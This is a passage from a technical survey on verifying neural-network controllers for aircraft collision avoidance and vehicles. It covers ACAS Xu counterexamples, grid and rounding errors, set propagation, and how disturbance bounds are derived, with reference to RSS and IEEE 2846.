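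They also asked how long the system could ignore an intruder, which matters if it has to deal with another one first. They removed a circle around the ownship from the set of starting positions and checked whether the rest was safe. The proof succeeded when the circle extended 11,600 feet ahead of the ownship and 2,000 feet behind it, but failed with a smaller circle that extended 10,000 feet ahead. Outside the larger circle, the system's earlier decisions make no difference to safety, so an analyst could use coarser cells there.

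### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran studied the original 45 networks over their full operating range. The ownship can fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s (about 1,300 km/h). Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, beyond the range of the networks. They assumed ideal conditions, such as perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, which favour the controller.

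They used a quantised controller and searched backwards from the unsafe set. Only relative position matters, so they placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divided the possible near mid-air collisions as follows:

| Quantity | Size of each part | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship position | 500 ft squares | 4 |
| Ownship speed | 100 ft/s | 11 |
| Intruder speed | 100 ft/s | 12 |
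| Ownship heading | 1.5 degrees | 240 |
| Previous advisory | – | 5 |
| Altitude difference | constant at zero, or shrinking to zero | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 1,267,200 partitions, and the program ran a separate backward search from each one.

The program usually found a route to a collision in less than a minute. Rounding could have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran ran the original networks without rounding from the starting state of each route, and the aircraft still collided.

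In one case, the networks issue a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an additional "do not turn" advisory might help. They are more worried by another case, where the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when a turn advisory takes it back in front.

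The usual safety measure for these systems, the risk ratio, can hide such a case. It divides the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system by the probability without it, so a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few new ones can still have a low ratio.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and used finer rounding, to 250 feet and 50 ft/s. The program checked 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes and found no route to a collision. The quantised controller is therefore safe in this speed range under the ideal assumptions.

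At lower speeds, between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the quantised controller was unsafe. After refining the grid, Bak and Tran found a collision for the original networks with the ownship at 964.1 ft/s. In this encounter, the aircraft start at different altitudes and lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. The quantised controller was also safe in this speed range for aircraft that stay at the same altitude.

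Collisions can also happen with slow intruders. In one 159-second encounter, the intruder flies at only 390.1 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advice changes from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The physical situation barely changes, but the bearing input to the network moves from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause of the collision.

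The proof for fast aircraft has two limits besides the ideal assumptions. It covers only the quantised controller. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that this amounts to analysing a surrogate system. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods for continuous time could cover the time between checks.

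### What random simulation would have found

The networks' designers had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and found that the probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 10,000. The noise, the manoeuvres or the networks could have caused these near collisions, and the overall probability does not separate these causes.

For a fairer comparison, Bak and Tran removed the noise and drew starting states uniformly from the full operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 such batches for aircraft whose altitude difference shrinks to zero.

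| | Same altitude | Altitude difference shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per batch, on average | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest ownship found by backward search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

At the same altitude, a single batch would almost certainly have shown that the networks can fail. In the other case, only about seven of the 150 million simulations ended in a collision. If the simulations were independent, a tester who ran one batch would have had about a 93 per cent chance of seeing no collisions. Collisions are so rare in this case because the aircraft have to reach the same horizontal position and the same altitude at the same moment.

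The networks can fail even when the ownship flies fast, as a collision at an ownship speed of 881.6 ft/s shows. The frequent collisions alone would give a misleading picture of this danger. In collisions at the same altitude, the ownship averaged 133.4 ft/s and the intruder 997.8 ft/s, so an engineer with only these results might conclude that the networks are safe whenever the ownship flies faster than about 500 ft/s.

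### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

The proof for HorizontalCAS and the collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype concern different networks at different speeds:

| | HorizontalCAS (2019) | ACAS Xu prototype (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons | 45, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons |
| Position inputs | *x* and *y* | Distance and bearing |
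| Ownship speed | 200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 185 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Turn-rate error | Up to 0.2 degrees per second after retraining | None |
| Controller in the safety proof | Networks without rounding | Quantised controller |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably aircraft speed. The 2019 proof covers only intruders slower than the ownship, and it failed when the speeds were equal. Many of the collisions found in 2022 involve an intruder several times as fast as the ownship.

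Bak and Tran ran a test with their aircraft flying at the speeds from the HorizontalCAS study. At those speeds, the backward search proved the quantised version of the larger networks safe from all 38,400 partitions, which agrees with the HorizontalCAS results where the two studies overlap.

The choice of input may also affect the results. HorizontalCAS uses *x* and *y* positions, which change smoothly as an intruder passes behind the ownship, so it cannot have the jump in bearing that Bak and Tran suspect contributed to the collision with the slow intruder. Neither study tested how much difference this makes.

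### Closed-loop work since then

Later proofs depend just as much on where the encounter begins. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) defined ten scenarios, each starting from a small set of positions, for the five ACAS Xu networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude. The two tools in the study proved the ownship safe in all ten. This result is consistent with the collisions Bak and Tran found, because their search covered every starting position and speed in the operating range.

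Teuber and colleagues returned to vertical advisories with larger networks of six hidden layers with 45 neurons each. They took a set of rules that mathematicians had already proved safe for all time and checked whether the networks ever break them, rather than building a graph. As in the 2019 study, the intruder flies level. The networks passed if the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but failed after each of the other six advisories checked. In one example, the ownship has been told to climb, the network reverses the advice to a strong descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

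This analysis uses different networks from the VerticalCAS proof and applies a harder test. It covers every state within the proven rules' safe region, with any previous advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only states that an encounter can reach under the networks' own advice, starting from 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation or from the top or bottom of the grid. A network could therefore fail the harder test because it gives dangerous advice in a state that the aircraft would never reach by following its advice. However, Teuber and colleagues did not check clear-of-conflict advisories, which the VerticalCAS proof includes.

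*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies a different analysis to networks based on VerticalCAS, bounding the probability of a collision instead of ruling it out.

The 45 ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test in 2026, but usually without a model of the aircraft's motion. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses them for 186 questions, each about the outputs of a single network and with a limit of 116 seconds. A tool by Akinwande and colleagues, which does analyse the closed loop, solved 10 of 12 test problems, including an aeroplane with 12 state variables. None of the 12 problems involves an ACAS system, and all have a fixed horizon of at most 50 steps.

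Other recent work aims to reproduce the table exactly. Boniol and colleagues encode it as a decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions about the state. The diagram gives the table's advisory at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues keep the networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS but add a small table of all the grid points where a network is wrong. Their networks are right for at least 97 per cent of the points, and the combined system is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times smaller for VerticalCAS.

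Exact agreement with the table removes the errors that compression introduces, but it does not prove that the aircraft stay apart, because an exact copy would reproduce any collisions the table allows. The table minimises an expected cost and may allow a small risk of collision to avoid many unnecessary alerts. Teuber and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis had already shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe.

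## Errors introduced by cells and time steps

Bak and Tran's safety proof for fast aircraft checked for collisions only once a second and covered only a quantised controller. Both limitations come from dividing continuous time and space into steps and cells, and either could cause the proof to miss a real collision. The division also creates paths that the real system cannot follow, but these can only cause false alarms.

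### How outward rounding adds up

Suppose the braking car starts in the cell with gaps of 20 to 21 m and speeds of 10 to 11 m/s, and the controller commands braking of 6 m/s² every half second until the car stops. In the worst real case, the car starts with a gap of 20 m and a speed of 11 m/s, and its brakes deliver only 5 m/s². It needs 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 m to stop, which leaves a gap of 7.9 m.

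The graph records only which cell the car is in. Each new step must therefore allow for the worst corner of that cell, where the gap is smallest and the speed highest:

| Time (s) | Worst real car | Worst successor in the graph | Worst corner of its cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.125 m, 8.5 m/s | 15.125 m, 8.5 m/s | 15 m, 9 m/s |
| 1.0 | 11.5 m, 6 m/s | 11.125 m, 6.5 m/s | 11 m, 7 m/s |
| 1.5 | 9.125 m, 3.5 m/s | 8.125 m, 4.5 m/s | 8 m, 5 m/s |
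| 2.0 | 8 m, 1 m/s | 6.125 m, 2.5 m/s | 6 m, 3 m/s |
| 2.5 | 7.9 m, stopped | 5.125 m, 0.5 m/s | 5 m, 1 m/s |
| 3.0 | 7.9 m, stopped | 4.9 m, stopped | 4 m, 1 m/s |

Rounding has reduced the gap by three metres, but the remaining 4.9 m would still be enough to avoid a collision. Once the car has stopped, however, it shares a cell with cars moving at up to 1 m/s, which can roll another 10 cm before they stop. Such a car can go from a gap of 4 m to 3.9 m, so the graph needs an edge to the cell for 3 to 4 m. In the next step, a car can go from 3 m to 2.9 m, and so on. After 5.5 seconds, the path reaches a collision.

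With smaller cells, a stopped car creeps forward more slowly in the graph but still hits the obstacle. If the cells measure 0.1 m by 0.1 m/s, the stopped car's cell includes speeds up to 0.1 m/s. At that speed a car rolls only a millimetre in one time step, but from the edge of its cell this is enough to enter the next one.

The remedy is to give speed zero its own row of cells and limit the next row to speeds above 0 and up to 1 m/s. A car in that row stops within 0.2 seconds, so every edge from the row leads to a speed-zero cell. The gap intervals must be half-open too. If the cells for 3 to 4 m and 4 to 5 m both contained a gap of exactly 4 m, a stopped car could still pass from one to the other. Tian and colleagues avoid such overlaps by including each interval's lower limit and excluding its upper limit. A stopped car then can't move to a cell with a smaller gap, and the path ends at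 4.9 m.

### Refining only where it helps

Smaller cells reduce the rounding loss while the car is moving. With the speed-zero row in place and half-open cells throughout, cells of 0.5 m by 0.5 m/s leave 6.9 m, and cells of 0.25 m by 0.25 m/s leave 7.4 m. But each halving of the cell dimensions quadruples the grid, from about 3,000 cells to 12,000 and then 48,000.

Counterexample-guided refinement splits only the cells that cause a false alarm:

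1. Search the graph for a path to an unsafe cell.
2. Follow the path edge by edge and compute which real states can take it.
3. If a real trajectory completes the path, stop. The vehicle is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, find the cell where the real states get stuck. Split it to separate the states that arrive there from those that could take the next edge, and search again.

Suppose the car must stop at least 5 m from the obstacle. The real car always does, but the graph contains a path that ends at 4.9 m. After the first step, this path is in the cell with gaps of 15 to 16 m and speeds of 8 to 9 m/s. Its next edge leads to speeds above 6 m/s half a second later, which is possible only if the car was moving faster than 8.5 m/s in that cell. The real car always arrives there at 8.5 m/s or less, so splitting the cell at 8.5 m/s removes the path. The worst remaining path ends at 5.6 m, so one extra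 cell is enough to prove the requirement.

The same comparison identifies the speed-zero row. A car that brakes for a full period in that row reaches exactly zero speed, but the edge to a smaller gap requires a positive speed. Repeatedly halving the cells would never separate zero speed from positive speeds. Refinement may also never end, since no method can both finish on every system and certify every safe one.

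### Collisions between updates

Checking for collisions once per period is enough for a stopped obstacle, because a car that hits it still has a gap of zero or less at the next update. But a search that checks only at updates can miss a collision with a cyclist crossing the road. Suppose the car must not enter a strip 2 m deep while the cyclist is there. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m in the half second between updates, so it can be 4 m before the strip at one update and 4 m past it at the next.

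A simple repair is to enlarge the unsafe set. Every moment is within a quarter of a second of some update, so the car is never more than 5 m from a position that the search checks. Extending the strip by 5 m on each side therefore catches every collision, but it makes the strip 12 m deep. For Bak and Tran's fastest aircraft, which approach each other at up to 2,400 ft/s, the same method would increase the forbidden radius from 500 to 1,700 feet and probably cause many false alarms.

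A tube, which encloses every state the vehicle passes through during the period, is usually tighter. For the example cell, the tube covers gaps from 15.125 to 21 m and speeds from 6.5 to 11 m/s, an area more than seven times that of the box at the end of the step. Tian and colleagues therefore compute two sets for each period. They use the tube to check for collisions and start the next step from the smaller set of end states. If they started from the tube, the analysis would treat the car as though it might not have moved.

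### Grid points without a margin

A program that tests one point per cell can also miss a collision. For example, suppose a cell covers gaps of 11 to 12 m and speeds of 10 to 11 m/s. With the weakest braking, a car at speed *v* stops in *v*²/10 metres. At the centre of the cell, where the gap is 11.5 m and the speed is 10.5 m/s, the car stops with 0.475 m to spare. But at a gap of 11 m and a speed of 11 m/s, it needs 12.1 m to stop, so it crashes.

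A margin equal to a Lipschitz constant times the grid spacing corrects this error. In this example, the remaining distance changes by at most 2.2 m per unit of change in the state, measured as the sum of the differences in gap and speed. Every state in the cell is within one unit of the centre, so the program may accept the whole cell only if the remaining distance at the centre is at least 2.2 m. It is 0.475 m, so the program may not accept the cell.

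*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out such margins for barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function *B* that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. It must also satisfy B(next state) ≤ λB(state) at every safe state, for some λ between 0 and 1. If *B* starts at or below zero, it therefore stays there, and the vehicle never becomes unsafe.

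When a new obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues keep the old certificate elsewhere and fit a new one in a box around the obstacle. They reuse the neural network that represents the old certificate and first try to change only the weights of its last layer. The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, but the program checks them only at grid points. If every state lies within η of a grid point, these margins are sufficient:

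start and unsafe states: W·L_φ·L_T·η

step condition: W·L_φ·L_T·(L_f(1 + L_π) + λ′)·η

*W* limits the total size of the new weights, and λ′ is the new certificate's λ. Each *L* is a Lipschitz constant: L_φ for the network's earlier layers, L_T for the map from the new box to the region where the old certificate applied, L_f for the motion and L_π for the controller. The step condition includes the extra factor because a small change in the state also changes the command and the next state. For the braking car and the small network used earlier, L_f is 1.5 and L_π is 2 if distances are measured by summing the differences in each variable, so the extra factor is 5.5 when λ′ = 1.

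A finer grid allows smaller margins but contains more points, so keeping the box small helps limit their number. On the mountain car benchmark, computing the original certificate took 796 seconds. For the second new obstacle, fitting the local certificate took 12 seconds and checking that it was compatible with the rest took 17. These certificates cover only the moments when the controller runs, so ruling out collisions between updates would require a separate check.

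### Rounding inside the computer

Computers store numbers in binary with a limited number of digits, so they can't represent a control period of 0.1 s exactly. The error is less than 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, but it matters if a successor lies on a cell boundary, because the program may then draw the edge to the wrong cell. A successor can easily lie on a boundary, since boundaries are usually round numbers. On the grid with half-size cells, the worst car's speed after the first step is exactly on a boundary, at 8.5 m/s. Half-open cells are more vulnerable to this error than closed ones because a state on a boundary belongs to only one half-open cell.

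A sound program rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up after each operation. Widening every box by a fixed tolerance would also be sound, but it would make a stopped car appear to creep again, because the box for a car stopped at 4 m would extend slightly below 4 m and touch the next cell. Directed rounding avoids this because 4 minus 0 is exact.

### A proof about a different controller

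An analyst can extend a quantised controller's certificate to the original network by treating the difference between their commands as an extra disturbance. For the small network used earlier, this difference can reach 1.5 m/s² between the centre and a corner of a cell. Together with the brake error of 1 m/s², it could reduce the braking from a 6 m/s² command to as little as 3.5 m/s², and the worst stopping distance from 11 m/s would grow from 12.1 to 17.3 m.

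Tian and colleagues avoid this loss by training the network with the rounding built in. Bak and Tran could not do this because they were analyzing the existing ACAS Xu networks. They could check each collision by rerunning it with the original networks, but they could not check a safety proof this way because it has no single run to repeat.

### Why a Hamilton-Jacobi grid can err in either direction

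Hamilton-Jacobi methods also use a grid, but they compute a number at each grid point instead of drawing edges. For the braking car, this number could be the distance left after stopping with the weakest brakes, d − v²/10. A solver approximates the underlying differential equation by working from one grid point to the next instead of using this formula.

The stopping distance grows with speed v at a rate of v/5. A simple solver starts with zero distance at zero speed and adds v/5 times the spacing for each row. With a spacing of 1 m/s, using the higher speed in each row gives a stopping distance of 13.2 m from 11 m/s, and using the lower speed gives 11 m. The true value is 12.1 m. Halving the spacing gives 12.65 and 11.55 m.

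Both versions converge to the right answer, but the second always underestimates the stopping distance. With a spacing of 1 m/s, it would classify a car travelling at 11 m/s with a gap of 11.5 m as safe, although the car can crash. In realistic problems, the error may be positive in some places and negative in others. Convergence alone therefore does not prove that the result on a particular grid is correct. A certificate requires either a proven bound on the solver's error, used as a margin, or a separate sound check of the result.

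### What each extra variable costs

With 100 cells per axis, every additional state variable multiplies the size of the grid by 100. The table assumes one bit of memory per cell and a computer that processes a billion cells per second:

| State variables | Example | Cells | Memory | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Car and stopped obstacle | 10⁴ | 1.25 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
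| 5 | Two aircraft at the same altitude | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 gigabytes | 10 seconds |
| 6 | The same aircraft with an altitude difference | 10¹² | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes |
| 12 | One quadrotor | 10²⁴ | 125 billion terabytes | 32 million years |

The number of edges per cell also grows with the number of variables. If a successor box touches three cells along each axis, each cell has 9 edges when there are two variables, 729 when there are six and 531,441 when there are twelve. Halving the cell width along every axis multiplies the number of cells by 4 for the car, which has two variables, and by 4,096 for the quadrotor, which has twelve.

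The computation needed for Hamilton-Jacobi grids grows exponentially in the same way. Manganaris and colleagues describe two methods that avoid the grid by training a neural network to approximate the value function, one from simulated experience and the other from the differential equation. However, training error in these networks can also make a losing state look safe.

### Following sets without a grid

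To propagate sets, Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that covers the polynomial's error. To run quickly on graphics processors, they keep the polynomials linear or nearly linear. For the braking car's first half second, a linear model is exact:

d′ = 16 + 0.5p − 0.25q + 0.125s

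v′ = 7.5 + 0.5q − 0.5s

The numbers *p*, *q* and *s* lie between −1 and 1 and represent the starting gap, the starting speed and the brake error. Because *s* appears in both formulas, they keep the link between gap and speed that a box loses. After the second step, the formulas give a smallest gap of 11.5 m, which matches the worst real car. The graph gives 11.125 m.

For more complicated motion, Shen and Chou divide each control period into short steps and enclose the motion in each one:

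1. Construct a polynomial in the starting state and time by repeatedly inserting the current approximation into the motion law and integrating.
2. Guess an interval for the remaining error.
3. Insert the polynomial and the interval into the motion law once more. If the new error interval lies inside the guess, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, enlarge the guess and try again.

Time is one of the polynomial's variables, so the enclosure covers every moment between updates. The method bounds the controller using CROWN, with the same slope for the upper and lower bounds. The command is then a linear Taylor model too, which preserves the dependencies between variables through the network.

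The method took 0.14 seconds for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. A grid with 100 cells per axis would need 10¹⁴⁴ cells for the six quadrotors. Their computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large in the position variables as the range covered by 100,000 simulated runs.

But this calculation covers only two seconds of flight from a small set of starting states. Over longer times, the sets can grow without bound. In tests of a neural controller for one quadrotor, 42 per cent of the trajectories eventually had reachable sets of infinite volume. Among the rest, the median set was 18.6 times as large as the sampled set at the longest horizon. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced these figures to 24 per cent and 6.2.

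A graph search can cover every starting state on the grid and all future time. To cover a 12-variable region with starting boxes one tenth as wide as the region, set propagation would need 10¹² calculations, so the number of calculations again grows exponentially with the number of variables. Set propagation is awkward even for the braking car, because some cars in the starting cell stop after 1.4 seconds and others after 2.2, so one formula has to cover both moving and stationary cars. Shen and Chou list such switches in motion and long horizons among the remaining difficulties. When they learn the motion model from data, their guarantee covers that model and not necessarily the real robot.

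ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition that compares verification tools for neural control systems. The 2025 round tested five tools on 12 benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present the latest round in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The team includes developers of CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, immrax and CROWN-Reach, which all propagate sets instead of searching a fixed grid.

### Compressing the state first

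A robot with dozens of state variables may in practice move in only a few coordinated ways. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) uses this to apply Morse graphs to robots far too complex for an ordinary grid. It trains one neural network to compress the robot's state into two numbers and another to predict how these numbers change, then builds the graph in this two-dimensional latent space. In an illustrative system with *N* variables, the original space needs 5 × 3ᴺ cells, or about 2.7 million for 12 variables, while the latent space needs about 2,000.

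Tests of the method used a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and a real three-fingered hand with 96. The table shows how well the method predicted which starting states lead to success. Precision is the share of predicted successes that succeed, and recall is the share of actual successes that the method predicted.

| Robot and task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing up | 91% | 91% |
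| Humanoid with limited speed | 78% | 96% |
| Hand pushing a cube | 90% | 97% |
| Hand lifting a cube | 65% | 100% |

These predictions are not certificates, since even for the standard humanoid task, 9 per cent of the states that the method accepted led to failure. This is only slightly better than accepting every state. With three latent dimensions instead of two, the method accepted every state and still reached a precision of 89 per cent, because the controller usually succeeds.

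The compression can map two different robot states to the same point, even if the robot stands up from one and falls from the other. Refining the latent grid cannot separate them. When Vieira and colleagues enlarged the margin for the humanoid by quadrupling the Lipschitz constant, precision rose by only one percentage point, to 92 per cent, while recall fell to 48 per cent. This suggests that most of the remaining errors come from the learned networks, not from the grid. They state that the method's estimate is not conservative and attribute this to randomness in training.

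### Are discrete abstractions unrealistic?

A safety proof needs only an over-approximation of the environment. It does not need the assumption that a discrete abstraction can model the environment faithfully, which Manganaris and colleagues call "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". The braking car's first graph was sound even though it let a stopped car creep into an obstacle. But Reissig and colleagues say that the practical use of such a graph depends on how accurate the approximation is.

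The graph requires a motion model and bounds on its errors, as do other methods. Manganaris and colleagues describe set propagation as fundamentally limited by its need for highly accurate models, and note that most successful demonstrations involve small simulated systems. They cite the LiDAR analysis by Sun and colleagues, which assumes linear motion, as one example of a restrictive discrete method. That assumption keeps the solver's equations simple, but the growth-bound construction also handles nonlinear motion.

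Their other objection, that discrete abstractions explode in size, is correct. Local refinement and unequal cells can delay this, but a uniform grid with 100 cells per axis becomes impractical at around six variables. Below that limit, graphs have an advantage in the requirements they can handle. Manganaris and colleagues credit discrete abstractions with supporting the widest range, including requirements that reachability methods usually can't express, such as visiting two places infinitely often.

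## Where disturbance bounds come from and what happens when they fail

Every edge in the graph depends on the disturbance bound. The growth bound formula uses the values in *w* without checking them, and searching the graph cannot reveal errors in them. Zhao and colleagues compared formal methods with simulation and road tests, and scored formal methods lowest for the realism of the models used. An analyst therefore has to justify the bound separately, using physical limits, agreed assumptions about other road users, recorded data or a model learned from data.

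### Physical limits

On a level road, tyre grip limits a car's braking to the friction coefficient times gravity, which is roughly 8 m/s² on dry asphalt and 1 m/s² on ice. If an operator keeps the car on roads with gradients of at most 6 per cent, gravity changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.6 m/s². Yuan and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Safe Learning and Planning for Multi-robot Systems*, note that wind speed is also limited, because air pressure and temperature vary only within limits.

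Physics limits how hard a car can brake but sets no minimum, because brakes can fail completely. The assumption that the braking car achieves at least 5 m/s² therefore has to come from brake tests, maintenance rules and a ban on driving in ice or snow.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

No physical law stops another driver from swerving into the car's path. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, conclude that no car can be guaranteed to avoid all accidents, because a car surrounded by other vehicles can do nothing to prevent one of them from hitting it. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), instead requires that the car never cause an accident and that it compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules that would prevent all accidents if every road user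 followed them.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes each rule as a condition that the car can check, paired with a proper response that it must carry out when the condition is about to fail. For a car following another, the condition is a minimum gap:

gap ≥ vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here *v* is the car's speed and v_f is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at no less than *b*. The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than b_f. The first three terms add up to the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping.

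Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s² and *b* is 5 m/s². The car must keep a gap of 34.4 metres if the vehicle ahead can brake at up to 10 m/s², but only 14.4 metres if that limit is 5 m/s². The required gap therefore depends heavily on the assumed braking limit of the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, leave such values to discussions with regulators.

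*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the RSS rules for distance along the road prevent collisions. To apply the RSS assumptions in a graph, an analyst adds the lead vehicle's speed to the state and treats that vehicle's braking as a disturbance between 0 and b_f.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) criticises RSS because real conditions vary too much for a single set of values. Mobileye and its owner Intel were using RSS in their test fleet at the time. The paper concludes that it is hard to guarantee safety without restricting the car too severely. For example, a car on snow may brake at only 2 m/s² while the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s² on a cleared stretch. At 20 m/s, the required gap is then 100.5 metres, and few drivers would leave that much space in traffic.

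One remedy is to divide the operating conditions into narrower classes, each with its own bounds. The car must then detect which class applies, and if it classifies snow as wet asphalt, it uses the wrong bound.

### Set-based prediction and hidden road users

RSS gives one formula per situation. Set-based prediction instead computes every position another road user could occupy at each future moment, given limits on its speed and acceleration. In a graph search that tracks time, the analyst can mark a cell unsafe at time *t* if the car's position in that cell overlaps one of these predicted positions.

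The method also works for road users the sensors cannot see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes any unseen area may contain a vehicle and bounds its unknown position and speed with intervals. A planner that used these predictions avoided all collisions in three simulated intersection scenarios while keeping a reasonable pace.

Intervals for hidden vehicles can be much wider than necessary, because they include vehicles that the sensors should have detected earlier. Suppose a parked lorry hides the last 20 metres of a side road, and one second ago the car's sensors showed that this stretch was empty. If no vehicle exceeds 14 m/s, a hidden one can have travelled at most 14 metres into it, so it is still at least 6 metres from the junction. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) builds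 on this idea by keeping a possible hidden vehicle only if it has a past path that fits the road map, the vehicle's physical limits and everything the sensors detected over several frames.

### The standard IEEE 2846

In April 2022, IEEE, an engineering association that issues technical standards, published IEEE 2846 to try to settle which assumptions developers must make. IEEE (2022) still lists the standard as active. In an overview from shortly before the standard's approval, IEEE (2022) describes seven driving scenarios and names the quantities that need a limit in each. For a vehicle ahead, that is its hardest braking, and for a vehicle behind, its longest response time, strongest acceleration and weakest braking.

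The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the overview defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but they appear only as symbols. According to the overview, regulation at the time contained only two relevant values. A German rule lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule for automatic lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

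A companion literature review shows why it is difficult to agree on bounds. The maximum pedestrian speeds it lists range from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running. At those speeds, a pedestrian could cover 3.6 or 24.8 metres in two seconds. A car that allowed for the higher speed would have to slow down for almost anyone on the pavement.

IEEE has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on choosing and validating the values. It has also approved an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025, which its working group lists as awaiting publication. The group states that the standard does not cover perception or prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer can therefore comply with the standard and still choose a bound that is too narrow.

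### Comparing the bound with recordings

Conformance testing checks whether recorded behaviour stays inside the sets that the model predicts. For the braking car, a test works as follows:

1. Record the car's state and the command at the start of a period.
2. Compute every state the model allows at the end of the period, using the assumed disturbance bound.
3. Check whether the recorded end state is one of them, after allowing for measurement error.

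Suppose the car starts at 10.5 m/s and the controller commands 6 m/s² of braking for half a second. With a brake error of up to 1 m/s², the final speed should be between 7 and 8 m/s. A recorded speed of 8.3 m/s means the brakes delivered only 4.4 m/s². If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, the true deceleration might be as high as 4.8 m/s², which is still below the assumed minimum of 5 m/s².

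A single recording outside the predicted set shows that the model or its bound is wrong. Recordings inside the set support the bound only for similar conditions, so a thousand stops on dry asphalt provide no evidence about stops on wet leaves.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, derived a disturbance bound from about 100 trials in which they drove model ships around a laboratory pool. They computed the force that their motion model did not account for and used the smallest and largest values of each component as the limits of the assumed range, with separate ranges for still water and waves. In two of 60 later trials with waves, the measured forces fell outside this range.

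Some violations were likely even if conditions had not changed. After 100 comparable trials, the next one has a 1 in 101 chance of setting a new maximum for a given force component, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For the forward and sideways forces together, that gives an average of up to 2.4 violations in 60 trials. The extremes of a sample are therefore not a safe bound without an added margin.

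Dietrich and colleagues point out that a force outside the range can still leave the ship inside its predicted set of positions. In their tests in waves, a ship that used the full sets to decide when to evade had no collisions in eight head-on encounters. When it used only the centres of the sets, it collided in 38 per cent of the encounters.

### Confidence over many steps

Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, choose a confidence level instead of taking the observed extremes. They treat the disturbance as the sum of a bounded part and a Gaussian part, which has no upper limit, and cut off the Gaussian part at the chosen level. They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale robot car. Three runs with a total of 261 samples provided the motion model and the bound, and a separate run served as the test:

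| Target | Share of the test run inside the predicted sets |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 98.2% |
| 99% | 98.2% |

Modares and colleagues describe the guarantee as met, but the robot achieved 98.2 per cent coverage against a target of 99 per cent. A short test can't show whether this was bad luck. If the run had 55 steps, for instance, 98.2 per cent would mean that one step fell outside. With a true coverage of 99 per cent and independent steps, about 42 per cent of runs of that length would have at least one such miss.

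In tests on a robot, a disturbance bound estimated from a single run was too small because the robot behaved differently from run to run. A developer who tests one car on one afternoon could set the bound too low for the same reason.

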